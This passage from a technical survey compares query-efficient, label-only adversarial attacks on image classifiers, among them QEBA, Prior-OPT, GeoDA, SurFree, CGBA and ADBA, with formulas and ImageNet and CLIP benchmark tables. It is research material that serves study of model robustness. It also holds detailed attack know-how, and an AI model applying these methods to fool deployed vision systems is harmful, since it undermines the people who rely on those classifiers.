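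The flat-boundary limits come closest to applying to a real attack. If a method treats all directions alike, its chance of success is the same for every normal, so the average over random normals is also its chance on any one image. HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT roughly treat directions this way, apart from their starting points, so the main uncertainty for them is the shape of the boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack's distance on ImageNet fell somewhat faster than the flat-boundary calculation predicts, so curvature may make the task a little easier than these limits imply.

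A method that favours some directions can do better than the limits on a particular image if the normals of real networks tend to lie near those directions.

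## Sampling where the gradient is likely to lie

The flat-boundary limits assume that the boundary normal n is equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true for image classifiers. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, for instance, so a smooth pattern of changes is more likely to line up with n than random noise is. An attacker who knows this can choose more informative probes. Some recent attacks get closer to the original image with 2,000 queries than HopSkipJumpAttack does with 10,000.

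### Probing inside a subspace

Li and colleagues built QEBA in 2020 by changing one step of HopSkipJumpAttack. QEBA draws its random directions from a k-dimensional subspace instead of the full d-dimensional space.

The part of the gradient outside the subspace is perpendicular to every probe, so it has no effect on the labels. The attack recovers the part inside as if the input had only k numbers, with a cosine of about 0.80√(q/k). Let ρ now stand for the share of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace. The cosine with the whole gradient is then

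c ≈ 0.80 ρ √(q/k)

In the full space the cosine is 0.80√(q/d), so sampling in the subspace helps if ρ is greater than √(k/d). It divides the number of labels needed to reach a given low cosine by ρ²d/k.

For ImageNet, Li and colleagues use k = d/16 = 9,408 and report that ρ can reach 0.5. With 100 labels and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a cosine of 0.041, twice the full-space value. They put the cosine at around 0.06, which is inconsistent with their own theorem, because even the largest constant it allows, 1, would give only 0.052. The formula would need a ρ of about 0.73 to give 0.06. Even so, doubling the cosine has the same effect as using four times as many labels in the full space.

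A random subspace gains nothing. It contains a share of about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, which exactly cancels the advantage of having fewer dimensions:

| Directions drawn from | k | ρ | Cosine with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 150,528 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Random subspace | 9,408 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| QEBA's subspace | 9,408 | 0.5 | 0.041 |

Staying in a subspace also limits how close the attack can get. If the boundary is flat and the ray stays in the subspace, that limit is r/ρ, or 2r for ρ = 0.5. By the flat-boundary calculation, reaching 5r takes about 2,600 labels in the subspace and 9,700 in the full space. Reaching 2.2r takes 26,000 and 55,000, so the saving falls from almost fourfold to about twofold as the attack approaches its limit.

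### Smooth patterns and principal components

Li and colleagues tried three ways to choose the subspace:

- **Bilinear interpolation.** The attack draws random noise on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it to 224 by 224, filling in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Every probe is therefore smooth.
- **Low frequencies.** The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The attack puts random noise only into the coarsest quarter of the waves in each direction.
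- **Principal components.** The attacker computes gradients on models they own and finds the 9,408 directions that capture most of their variation. Li and colleagues used 280,000 images and averaged the gradients of five networks for each.

They ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 network with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. The table shows how often each attack brought the mean squared change below 0.0001, which is an l2 distance of 3.9:

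| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Bilinear | Low frequencies | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

QEBA did about as well with 10,000 queries as HopSkipJumpAttack did with 20,000, a smaller saving than the factor of four from the cosine. The comparison is rough because it used only 50 pairs. The principal components took the most preparation and did no better than plain smoothness. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 images were too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions.

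Gradients are only partly smooth. With ρ = 0.5, three quarters of the gradient's squared length lies outside the subspace. Some of it probably comes from the edges of objects. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, compared neighbouring pixels in 50 ImageNet images and found that the more two pixels differed in value, the less often their gradients had the same sign. Their attack therefore smooths each random probe with a filter that averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value in x0, so the noise on the two sides of an edge stays separate.

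Much smaller subspaces can work when the query budget is tiny. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, searched a low-frequency subspace of 972 dimensions with at most 1,000 queries per image. For signed sums, a subspace that small would beat the full space if it contained more than 8% of the gradient's length. But their attack uses Bayesian optimisation rather than gradient estimation. It fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses that model to pick the next query. Bayesian optimisation works poorly in many dimensions, so they needed the subspace.

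### Sparse gradients

An attacker may expect a few coordinates to dominate the gradient without knowing which ones. The attacker then can't choose a useful subspace in advance, but can use the labels to find those coordinates. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, find them with one-bit compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from the signs of random measurements.

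They call a gradient compressible if the sum of its coordinates' absolute values is at most √s times its length. Any gradient with at most s nonzero coordinates meets this condition, and so can one with many more if most of them are small. For a gradient in a random direction, s would have to be about 0.64d, where d is the number of coordinates, so a small s is a strong assumption.

The method takes the usual signed sum and looks for the vector that has the largest dot product with it, among vectors that have length at most 1 and satisfy the same condition. In practice this means shrinking every coordinate of the signed sum by the same amount, setting the small ones to zero and rescaling the rest. It takes no extra queries. If each label is right with probability p, the distance between the estimate and the true unit gradient is at most √δ, with high probability, once the number of labels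 reaches the order of

s log(2d/s) / (δ² (p − 1/2)²)

The dimension d appears only inside the logarithm. With s = 100, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet roughly doubles the number of labels, whereas without sparsity it grows 49-fold. Cai and colleagues use the estimate to minimise convex functions from comparisons. Without an assumption like sparsity, the number of queries for that task has to grow at least in proportion to d.

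For image classifiers, each estimate has too few labels to pick out any but the largest coordinates of the gradient. If an attacker on ImageNet sums 200 random directions, each signed by its label, a coordinate stands out from the noise in the other 150,527 only if its size is at least about 40% of the gradient's length. At most six coordinates can be that large. With 10,000 labels the threshold falls to about 6%, which is still more than 20 times the size of a typical coordinate in an evenly spread gradient. The attacker could use the same labels to look for a few dominant wave patterns instead of pixels, but the threshold would not change.

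### Borrowing the gradient of another model

An attacker can use a surrogate model to guess the direction of the target's gradient without querying the target. Networks trained on similar data often have somewhat similar gradients, and the attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient exactly.

Prior-OPT, the attack by Ma and colleagues, needs the surrogate's gradient of the ray distance g. Since g comes from a binary search, it has no formula to differentiate. Their solution has two steps:

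1. Run the binary search on the surrogate to find where the current ray crosses its boundary. Call this distance λ.
2. Hold λ fixed and compute how the surrogate's margin at x0 + λθ/‖θ‖ changes as θ turns. This is an ordinary gradient calculation.

For a θ of length 1, the gradient of the negative margin −S with respect to θ is −λ‖∇S‖ (n − (n·θ)θ), where S and n belong to the surrogate. The gradient of g differs only in the size of the factor in front of the brackets, so the two gradients point the same way.

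In a targeted attack, the ray may reach the target class on the model under attack but miss it on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then use another class for the surrogate's calculation, so the resulting direction may be less relevant.

The attack then combines the surrogate's direction with random ones. Starting with the surrogate's, it makes them all perpendicular by subtracting from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones. The simplest version, Prior-Sign-OPT, then queries one label per direction and adds up the signed directions as before, so the surrogate's direction counts no more than any random one. Even if the surrogate's gradient were perfect, adding 199 random directions to it would reduce the estimate's cosine with the true gradient to 1/√200, or 0.07.

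Prior-OPT weights the directions by how much they matter. It first adds up the signed random directions into a single vector. Then it measures the slope of g along that vector and along the surrogate's direction, with a binary search for each, and multiplies each direction by its slope. If α is the cosine between the surrogate's direction and the true gradient, then

average of c² = α² + (1 − α²) (2(q − 2)/π + 1) / (d − 1)

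The first term comes from the surrogate, and the second is what the random directions recover from the rest of the gradient. For ImageNet with q = 200, the formulas from Ma and colleagues give these cosines:

| Surrogate's cosine α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.30 |
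| 1 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 1 |

A surrogate gradient with α = 0.1 points 84 degrees away from the true gradient, but an attacker without the surrogate would need about 2,400 labels to get an equally accurate estimate. Once α is much above 0.03, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the surrogate.

### When the surrogate is poor

By the same formula, almost no surrogate should do harm. Ma and colleagues show that Prior-OPT with one surrogate beats Sign-OPT if α² is greater than about 2/(πd). On ImageNet, α only has to exceed 0.002, which is less than the typical cosine of a random vector. If the surrogate's direction is useless, the slope of g along it is close to zero, so it gets almost no weight.

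The experiments are less reassuring. The table gives mean l2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries. The only surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

| Target model | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | Two surrogates | Five surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 5.95 | 3.75 | 2.16 |
| Swin | 9.90 | 9.63 | 4.90 | 2.58 |
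| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.61 | |

Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate more than halved the distance for ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same network. The other three targets are vision transformers, which have a different design. The surrogate barely helped on Swin and made the result worse on ViT. Adding ConViT, also a vision transformer, as a second surrogate made Prior-OPT much better than Sign-OPT on all three.

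On ViT, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 reached a smaller distance than Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries, 22.7 against 25.3, but was behind at 5,000. Its extra binary searches may explain much of why it fell behind. The formula compares attacks that use the same number of directions, but Prior-OPT also measures two slopes by binary search. If each slope takes 14 labels, as given earlier for OPT, the two would add 14% to an estimate that uses 200 labels. The observed loss is of a similar size, since Prior-OPT's distance after 10,000 queries is about what Sign-OPT had reached after 8,600.

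### Looking ahead with momentum

An attack can also reuse its own past estimates, but they help only if the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured this for HopSkipJumpAttack on 50 images and found that successive gradients were not very similar during the first 50 steps, then became increasingly similar. With the attack's original settings, 50 steps take about 25,000 queries, so most query budgets would run out before simply averaging in old estimates helped.

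ARS-OPT, from Xu and colleagues, combines estimates differently. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, in which the search computes each gradient at a point ahead of its current position. The attack keeps two directions, the current one θ and a momentum direction m, which start out equal. Each step goes as follows:

1. Form the lookahead direction (1 − w)θ + wm, where w is a weight between 0 and 1.
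2. Turn the lookahead direction slightly towards each of q random directions, query one label each time, and add up the signed directions.
3. Scale the sum to length 1, measure the slope of g along it and multiply the two. This is the small estimate.
4. Divide the small estimate by the average of c² to get the large estimate.
5. Move from the lookahead direction against the small estimate to get the new θ. Move m against the large estimate.

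The two estimates point in the same direction but differ in size. The smaller one is the true gradient's projection onto the signed sum, so updating θ with it gives a short step that is likely to reduce the distance. The larger one is correct on average but too noisy to update θ directly, so it is used to update m, where errors from different steps partly cancel.

Xu and colleagues prove a rate of 1/T² for T steps of an idealised version, so halving the gap to the shortest distance takes about 1.4 times as many steps. At Sign-OPT's rate of (ln T)/T, it takes more than twice as many. Both rates assume that g is convex, but real ray distances are not.

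Even if g were convex, the bound wouldn't improve on what smoothness already implies about the starting point until T reached about 2 divided by the average of c². For ImageNet with 200 labels per estimate, this is about 2,400 steps, or 470,000 labels. In a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, it falls to about 150 steps, or 30,000 labels. The theorem therefore can't explain why momentum helps within 10,000 queries, but it is a reason to try combining momentum with a subspace.

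PARS-OPT adds surrogates to ARS-OPT as Prior-OPT adds them to Sign-OPT. It also estimates how much of the gradient the surrogates capture and takes larger momentum steps when they capture more. A surrogate with α = 0.1 would cut the number of steps before the guarantee starts by a factor of about 3.6, according to the formula from Xu and colleagues.

### Subspaces, surrogates and momentum compared

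The same paper tests these ideas on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean l2 distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Versions marked S draw random directions from a subspace of 56 × 56 × 3 dimensions. Each attack with surrogates uses two.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
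| HopSkipJumpAttack | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| PARS-OPT-S | 3.45 | 3.85 | 8.33 | 4.80 |

PARS-OPT did best in untargeted attacks. On Inception-v4, its distance after 2,000 queries was 9.91, lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's after 10,000. ARS-OPT-S came fairly close to PARS-OPT's results without needing any other model. None of the benchmarked attacks that rely on the shape of the boundary had the lowest distance in any of the four columns.

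When the attack had no surrogate, sampling from a subspace helped in every setting. On Inception-v4, QEBA got closer to the original image with 4,000 queries than HopSkipJumpAttack did with 10,000. On Swin, QEBA needed between 6,000 and 8,000 queries to match HopSkipJumpAttack's result with 10,000. The difference between the two models may be partly due to image size. Inception-v4 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the full space has 268,203 dimensions and a subspace of the same size leaves out more of them.

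Surrogates gave almost no benefit in targeted attacks. PARS-OPT's final distances were within 3% of ARS-OPT's, and adding surrogates to ARS-OPT-S made the results worse on both models. Perhaps the changes that weaken the original class are similar across networks, but the changes that lead to one particular other class are less so. Momentum, by contrast, helped much more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones.

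Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Here they counted an untargeted attack as successful if the l2 distance was below √(0.001d), or 12.3 for a 224 by 224 image:

| Attack | Success after 2,000 queries | Success after 10,000 queries | Mean distance after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 15.2% | 19.4% | 35.71 |
| ARS-OPT | 16.2% | 30.7% | 24.02 |
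| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 50.1% | 73.4% | 10.43 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 48.7% | 78.8% | 8.38 |

Most of the improvement comes from the surrogates. These were ResNet-50 and ConViT, so ordinary image classifiers were useful guides to a model trained quite differently.

### Starting from the image's own frequencies

Prior knowledge can also help before the first query. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, an untargeted attack that uses the frequencies in the original image to choose its first direction. DPAttack is mainly for l-infinity distance, so it changes every value by the same amount and only has to decide whether to raise or lower each one.

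The attack chooses the signs without querying the classifier. It divides the image into small blocks, applies the discrete cosine transform to each, and measures how much each frequency's strength varies from block to block. Then it draws random noise with the same variation at each frequency, converts the noise back to pixels and keeps only the signs.

Classifiers may be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images. For a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the brightness and colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness, so variation does not fully explain sensitivity.

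The starting direction still worked well on ResNet-50. The boundary along it was at an average l-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction. ADBA is a 2025 attack that also searches over signs and begins by moving every value in the same direction.

DPAttack then improves the signs by flipping groups of them:

1. Find runs of neighbouring values with the same sign and treat each run as a unit. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 runs instead of 150,528 separate values.
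2. Combine the runs into a few large groups. Take two groups at a time and flip the signs in each separately, which gives two candidate directions.
3. Query both candidates at the current distance. If neither gives a wrong label, keep the old direction. If one does, compare it with an earlier success. If both do, reduce the distance until one of them fails.
4. Continue with the next pair, then split the groups into smaller ones and repeat.

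ADBA makes similar comparisons but divides the image into equal pieces, which can split a run. The table gives success rates within an l-infinity distance of 0.05, on 200 images per model. The CLIP model is larger than the one Xu and colleagues attacked, and it was tested on images from ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in unusual positions.

| Queries | ResNet-50, ADBA | ResNet-50, DPAttack | CLIP, ADBA | CLIP, DPAttack |
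|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 61.0% | 78.5% |

HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 6% of the ResNet-50 images with 50 queries. But the limit of 0.05 is loose. It lets every value change by about 13 brightness levels, which is an l2 distance of 19.4 for a 224 by 224 image. That distance is about seven times the median that HopSkipJumpAttack reached after 20,000 queries in its own ImageNet experiments, so DPAttack used few queries on a much easier task than finding the closest adversarial example.

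Both parts of the method contribute. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, the full attack succeeded on 85.5% of images. The success rate fell to 70.5% when the attack started from Gaussian noise, and to 77.0% when it went back to equal pieces.

A better start saves a fixed number of queries, so it matters most when the budget is small. On ResNet-50, the frequency-based start was at an average l2 distance of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise. If the closest adversarial example is at a distance of 1, signed sums would need only about 190 labels to cover that difference, according to the flat-boundary calculation. Prior-OPT shows the same effect. When Ma and colleagues started it from a white-box attack on the surrogate, its distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries was 12.2, compared with 18.1 without that start. After 10,000 queries, the distance was slightly worse with the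 white-box start, at 4.5 compared with 4.0.

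## Using the shape of the boundary in place of gradient estimates

An attacker can also use fewer labels by making an assumption about the boundary's shape, for example that it is nearly flat. Some of these attacks estimate fewer normals, while others estimate none and find better rays by trial and error. How well they work depends largely on how curved the boundary is, and it is much more curved in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones.

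### One normal for a flat boundary

On a flat boundary, the normal n is the same everywhere. If x_b is any point on the boundary, a ray from x0 along n reaches the boundary at distance

r = n·(x_b − x0)

A ray from x0 to the boundary in any other direction θ is longer than the ray along n, by the factor 1/(n·θ) given earlier. An attacker who knew n exactly at one boundary point, however far from x0, could therefore find the closest adversarial example with one binary search from x0 along n.

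Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based an untargeted attack on this idea in *GeoDA* (2020). GeoDA adds up signed random directions at a boundary point, much as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but then uses the sum as the new ray. An estimate with cosine c gives a distance of r/c. With 10,000 labels in one estimate on ImageNet, c is about 0.2, so the distance is about 5r. Getting that close through many small turns would take about 9,700 labels, so on a flat boundary GeoDA mainly saves binary searches.

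Real boundaries curve, so the normal at x_b differs from the normal at the closest point. GeoDA therefore repeats the procedure from each new boundary point. Rahmati and colleagues prove that if the normals are exact and the boundary's radius of curvature is larger than r, the excess distance g − r eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ in each round.

The same factor determines how GeoDA divides its queries. Later rounds shrink the errors of earlier ones, so accuracy matters most at the end. In the paper's bound, round i adds an error proportional to λ^(−i)/√N_i, where N_i is the number of labels in that round. For a fixed total, the sum of these errors is smallest when

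N_(i+1) / N_i = λ^(−2/3)

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 after tests on 10 images, so each round gets 41% more labels than the one before. With 70 labels in the first round, a budget of 20,000 covers 14 rounds, and the last uses about 5,800. HopSkipJumpAttack runs 42 rounds on the same budget.

On 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, GeoDA's median l2 distance was 11.76 after 1,000 queries and 1.06 after 20,000, compared with 14.56 and 1.85 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Sampling from low frequencies reduced GeoDA's distances to 8.16 and 1.01, so the smaller subspace helped mainly at the start.

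### Turning along a semicircle

GeoDA discards the old ray, whereas SurFree, the 2021 attack by Maho and colleagues, rotates it within a plane that contains x0, the current boundary point x_b and one random direction.

A flat boundary crosses this plane in a straight line. The closest point on that line to x0 is the foot of the perpendicular, where the lines to x0 and x_b meet at a right angle. By Thales's theorem, this point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x0 to x_b, so the attacker only has to search along the circle. If the direction from x0 turns by ψ away from x_b, it meets the circle at distance g cos ψ from x0, where g is the distance from x0 to x_b. A binary search can find the closest point because, along the circle from x_b towards x0, the label is wrong up to that point and original after it.

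SurFree tests turns of 30, 20 and 10 degrees, in that order, trying each in one direction and then the other. It stops at the first wrong label and then searches between that angle and the next larger one. If all six turns fail, it drops the plane, reduces all the test angles by 2% and draws another random direction.

On the toy classifier, the 60-degree ray from x0 = (0.3, 0) meets the boundary at a distance of 0.4266. SurFree's first plane would go as follows:

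| Query | Turn | Distance from x0 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° anticlockwise | 0.369 | 0 |
| 2 | 30° clockwise | 0.369 | 1 |
| 3 | 35° clockwise | 0.349 | 1 |
| 4 | 37.5° clockwise | 0.338 | 0 |
| 5 | 36.25° clockwise | 0.344 | 0 |
| 6 | 35.625° clockwise | 0.347 | 0 |

The attack keeps the point from query 3. It has used six labels to shorten the distance by 18%, to within about 5% of the minimum of 0.332.

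An optional extra step accounts for the boundary's curvature. It measures the distance to the boundary at half the turn, fits a parabola to the three distances and moves to the parabola's lowest point. In this example, that would be a turn of 51 degrees and a distance of 0.334. But the step takes two more binary searches, and on MNIST it slowed the attack on average.

The toy example makes SurFree look too efficient because two dimensions contain only one plane. On ImageNet, reaching the closest point of a flat boundary exactly would take 150,527 planes. Progress in each plane depends on the squared cosine between the random direction and the sideways part of n, which averages about 1/d. If each plane takes six queries, SurFree gains about 0.17/d per query, while each label in a signed sum contributes about 0.64/d. SurFree should therefore need about four times as many queries as an attack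 that estimates n.

In practice SurFree starts faster than HopSkipJumpAttack, so other features must make up for its lack of gradient estimates. SurFree can improve the image within its first few queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack normally uses 100 labels for its first estimate. SurFree also draws its directions from low frequencies and scales them to match the original image. In tests by Maho and colleagues, these two changes reduced the mean distance after 1,000 queries from 17.2 to 10.2.

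### Triangles instead of circles

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, also turn the ray within random planes. They consider the triangle formed by x0, the current adversarial image and the next one. If β is the angle at x0 and α is the angle at the next image, the law of sines gives

new distance = old distance × sin(α + β) / sin α

With α = 90 degrees, this is the old distance times cos β, so the new image lies on SurFree's circle. Triangle Attack starts at this angle and adjusts it by up to 5.7 degrees either way. A larger α gives a shorter distance, but the classifier is more likely to return the original label. The attack raises α after each success and lowers it slightly after each failure.

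Triangle Attack saves queries mainly by not returning to the boundary after each turn. It abandons a plane after two failed queries, and otherwise makes at most two rounds of binary search on the angle. More precise searches lowered its success rate because they left fewer queries for new planes.

With 1,000 queries on ResNet-18, Triangle Attack got within an l2 distance of 3.9 of the original for 51.5% of images, compared with 36.0% for SurFree, 30.5% for GeoDA and 12.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack. But even with 10,000 queries, its success rate stayed below about 60%. One likely reason is that it never turns the ray by less than 11.25 degrees, and few random planes allow such a large turn close to the nearest boundary point. SurFree avoids this by shrinking its test angles.

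### Choosing the plane with an estimated normal

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) combines the semicircle search with gradient estimation. In round t, it estimates n from 30√t labels, then searches along a semicircle in the plane that contains the old ray and this estimate. The earlier calculation for a flat boundary assumed that the attack turns the ray by the best possible angle, and the semicircle search finds that angle.

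Keeping the old ray makes poor estimates useful. Suppose the boundary is flat, the current distance is 2r, and the cosine between the estimate and n is 0.1. A ray along the estimate alone, as in GeoDA, would meet the boundary at 10r. The semicircle search turns the old ray slightly and reaches the boundary at about 1.98r.

The semicircle also helps when the estimate is exact but the boundary is curved. From the 60-degree ray on the toy classifier, one step with the exact normal gives 0.391 for HopSkipJumpAttack, 0.364 for GeoDA and 0.347 for CGBA.

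### What curvature does

The toy boundary curves around x0, so it is always closer to x0 than its tangent line is. This makes the attacks easier than they would be on a boundary that curves the other way, around a small region of the wrong class.

Suppose that, in a plane, the target class fills a disc of radius 1 whose centre is 10 away from x0, so the closest point of the disc is 9 away. A ray from x0 at 5 degrees to the line through the centre meets the disc at a distance of 9.47, where the exact normal is at 61 degrees to the ray. GeoDA would next send a ray from x0 in the direction of that normal, which would miss the disc. CGBA's semicircle passes through the disc and leaves it on the far side, at a distance of 9.34.

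Reza and colleagues designed a variant, CGBA-H, for such cases. It turns the ray by half the angle to the estimated normal, then a quarter, then an eighth, until the point on the semicircle has the target label. From there, it runs a binary search straight towards x0. In the disc example, the third turn succeeds and the search ends at 9.10.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) measured the curvature of image classifiers' boundaries by fitting circles to them in the planes that CGBA searches. Dividing the current distance from x0 by the circle's radius gives 0.67 in the toy example and 9.5 in the disc example. On ImageNet, for images within 40 of the original, this ratio was typically between 0.4 and 1.1 in untargeted attacks and between 9 and 26 in targeted ones. GeoDA's proof requires the ratio to be below 1 at the closest point, so its assumption is reasonable for untargeted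 attacks and badly wrong for targeted ones.

The results on ResNet-50 are consistent with this. In targeted attacks with 5,000 queries, the median distance was 21.8 for CGBA-H, 34.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 41.7 for CGBA. By 10,000 queries, CGBA had a smaller median distance than HopSkipJumpAttack, and CGBA-H still had the smallest of the three up to 20,000.

Measuring the curvature during an attack helped little. Sun used the fitted circles to choose each step and reached 62.8 after 1,000 targeted queries, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H. Adversarially trained networks had much flatter boundaries than ordinary ones, so attacks that assume a flat boundary suit them better.

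### Comparing directions at one distance

RayS, a 2020 attack for l-infinity distance, searches for the direction with the shortest ray distance without using normals or planes. It moves every value up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of d plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all pluses and flips the signs in one block of values at a time, moving from large blocks to smaller ones and keeping each flip that shortens the ray distance.

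Since RayS knows the current distance g, it can usually judge a flip with one query at g, the same test that Sign-OPT uses for small turns. As with Sign-OPT, a narrow region of the wrong class can make the answer misleading, which causes RayS to reject a good flip. After each successful flip, RayS also needs a binary search to update g, which takes about 10 queries according to *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024).

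ADBA skips this measurement. For its best direction, it stores only a limit, a distance at which the label is wrong. It then flips two different blocks and tests both candidates at the limit:

- If both labels are original, ADBA keeps the old direction.
- If one label is wrong, that candidate wins.
- If both are wrong, the labels don't show which candidate is better. ADBA tries a shorter distance, and goes back up if both labels are then original.

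For example, suppose the limit is 0.40 and the two candidates reach the boundary at 0.21 and 0.28. Both get a wrong label at 0.40, the original label at 0.20 and a wrong label at 0.30. At 0.25 the first gets a wrong label and the second gets the original, so the search keeps the first candidate after eight queries and lowers the limit to 0.25.

A loose limit can let a worse direction replace a better one. For example, if the old direction reaches the boundary at 0.30 but its limit is 0.40, a candidate at 0.35 passes the test. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that checking for this mistake doubled the number of queries and barely helped.

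If each candidate has probability p of reaching the boundary before the trial distance, the two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest, at one half, when the trial distance is the median distance to the boundary. A comparison then takes two trials, or four queries, on average. This assumes that the candidates are independent, although they share most of their signs. An improved version of ADBA estimates the median from a fitted distribution, at about three quarters of the limit. It used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison on six networks, while simple halving used between 4.3 and 4.8.

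The improved version succeeded on 99.3% of ImageNet images against ResNet-50, within an l-infinity distance of 0.05. It took 686 queries on average, compared with 1,244 for RayS. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 12.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the median distance of 0.007 that its l-infinity version reached after 20,000 queries on the same type of network. Wang, Zuo and colleagues may have run the l2 version.

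*DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) uses a stricter test for l2 distance. A query slightly closer than g shows whether a new direction is better by at least a set percentage. The attack measures the new distance, using four to eight queries, only if the direction passes this test. The threshold should be high enough to skip gains that aren't worth measuring, but not so high that it rejects useful ones. The attack sets it with a parameter that falls slowly as the attack runs. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, starting values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 gave average distances of 0.79, 0.72 and 0.88.

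### Small and large budgets

Attacks that estimate few or no normals might be expected to lead at first and then fall behind. Reza and colleagues compared several of them on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50:

| Attack | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 6.46 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
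| GeoDA | 8.41 | 4.72 | 3.54 | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.58 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.73 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 4.42 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

Triangle Attack fits the pattern best. It beat HopSkipJumpAttack at 2,500 queries but was well behind at 5,000. GeoDA fell behind more slowly, though in its own paper it stayed ahead up to 20,000 queries. SurFree stayed ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack throughout, so it doesn't fit the pattern here.

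The benchmark by Xu and colleagues gives a different result for SurFree, which led HopSkipJumpAttack early on Inception-v4 but later fell behind. SurFree's mean distance was 38.48 after 2,000 queries and 13.82 after 10,000, compared with 44.53 and 11.65 for HopSkipJumpAttack. The use of means instead of medians can't fully explain this, because Maho and colleagues also used means and found SurFree ahead on ResNet-18 after 10,000 queries, with a mean distance of 2.72 compared with 3.48. The larger images that Inception-v4 takes, or different starting points, may also matter.

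HopSkipJumpAttack is also a weak baseline in these ImageNet tests, because it searches the full space while SurFree favours low frequencies. QEBA, which estimates normals from low frequencies, overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries in the same ResNet-18 experiment and reached 2.09 by 10,000.

The clearest test compares SurFree with CGBA, because both search semicircles and only CGBA estimates a normal. Reza and colleagues ran both on 100 images with low-frequency subspaces of different sizes:

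| Dimensions | Attack | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | SurFree | 8.93 | 4.79 | 1.62 |
| | CGBA | 10.49 | 4.09 | 1.19 |
| 9,408 | SurFree | 9.88 | 5.26 | 1.71 |
| | CGBA | 5.29 | 2.42 | 0.88 |

In the larger subspace, random planes worked better at 1,000 queries, but estimated normals worked better from 2,500 queries onward. In the smaller subspace, estimated normals worked better at every budget, because the same number of labels gives a more accurate estimate in fewer dimensions. Avoiding gradient estimates therefore makes most sense when the budget is small and the attacker can't narrow the search space.

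An attacker can also switch methods partway. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran Triangle Attack for 2,000 queries and then added QEBA's gradient estimates. Against ResNet-18, this combination got within a distance of 3.9 on 95% of images with 7,000 queries, while the best existing attack needed 9,000 to reach 92%.

### Finding the target class first

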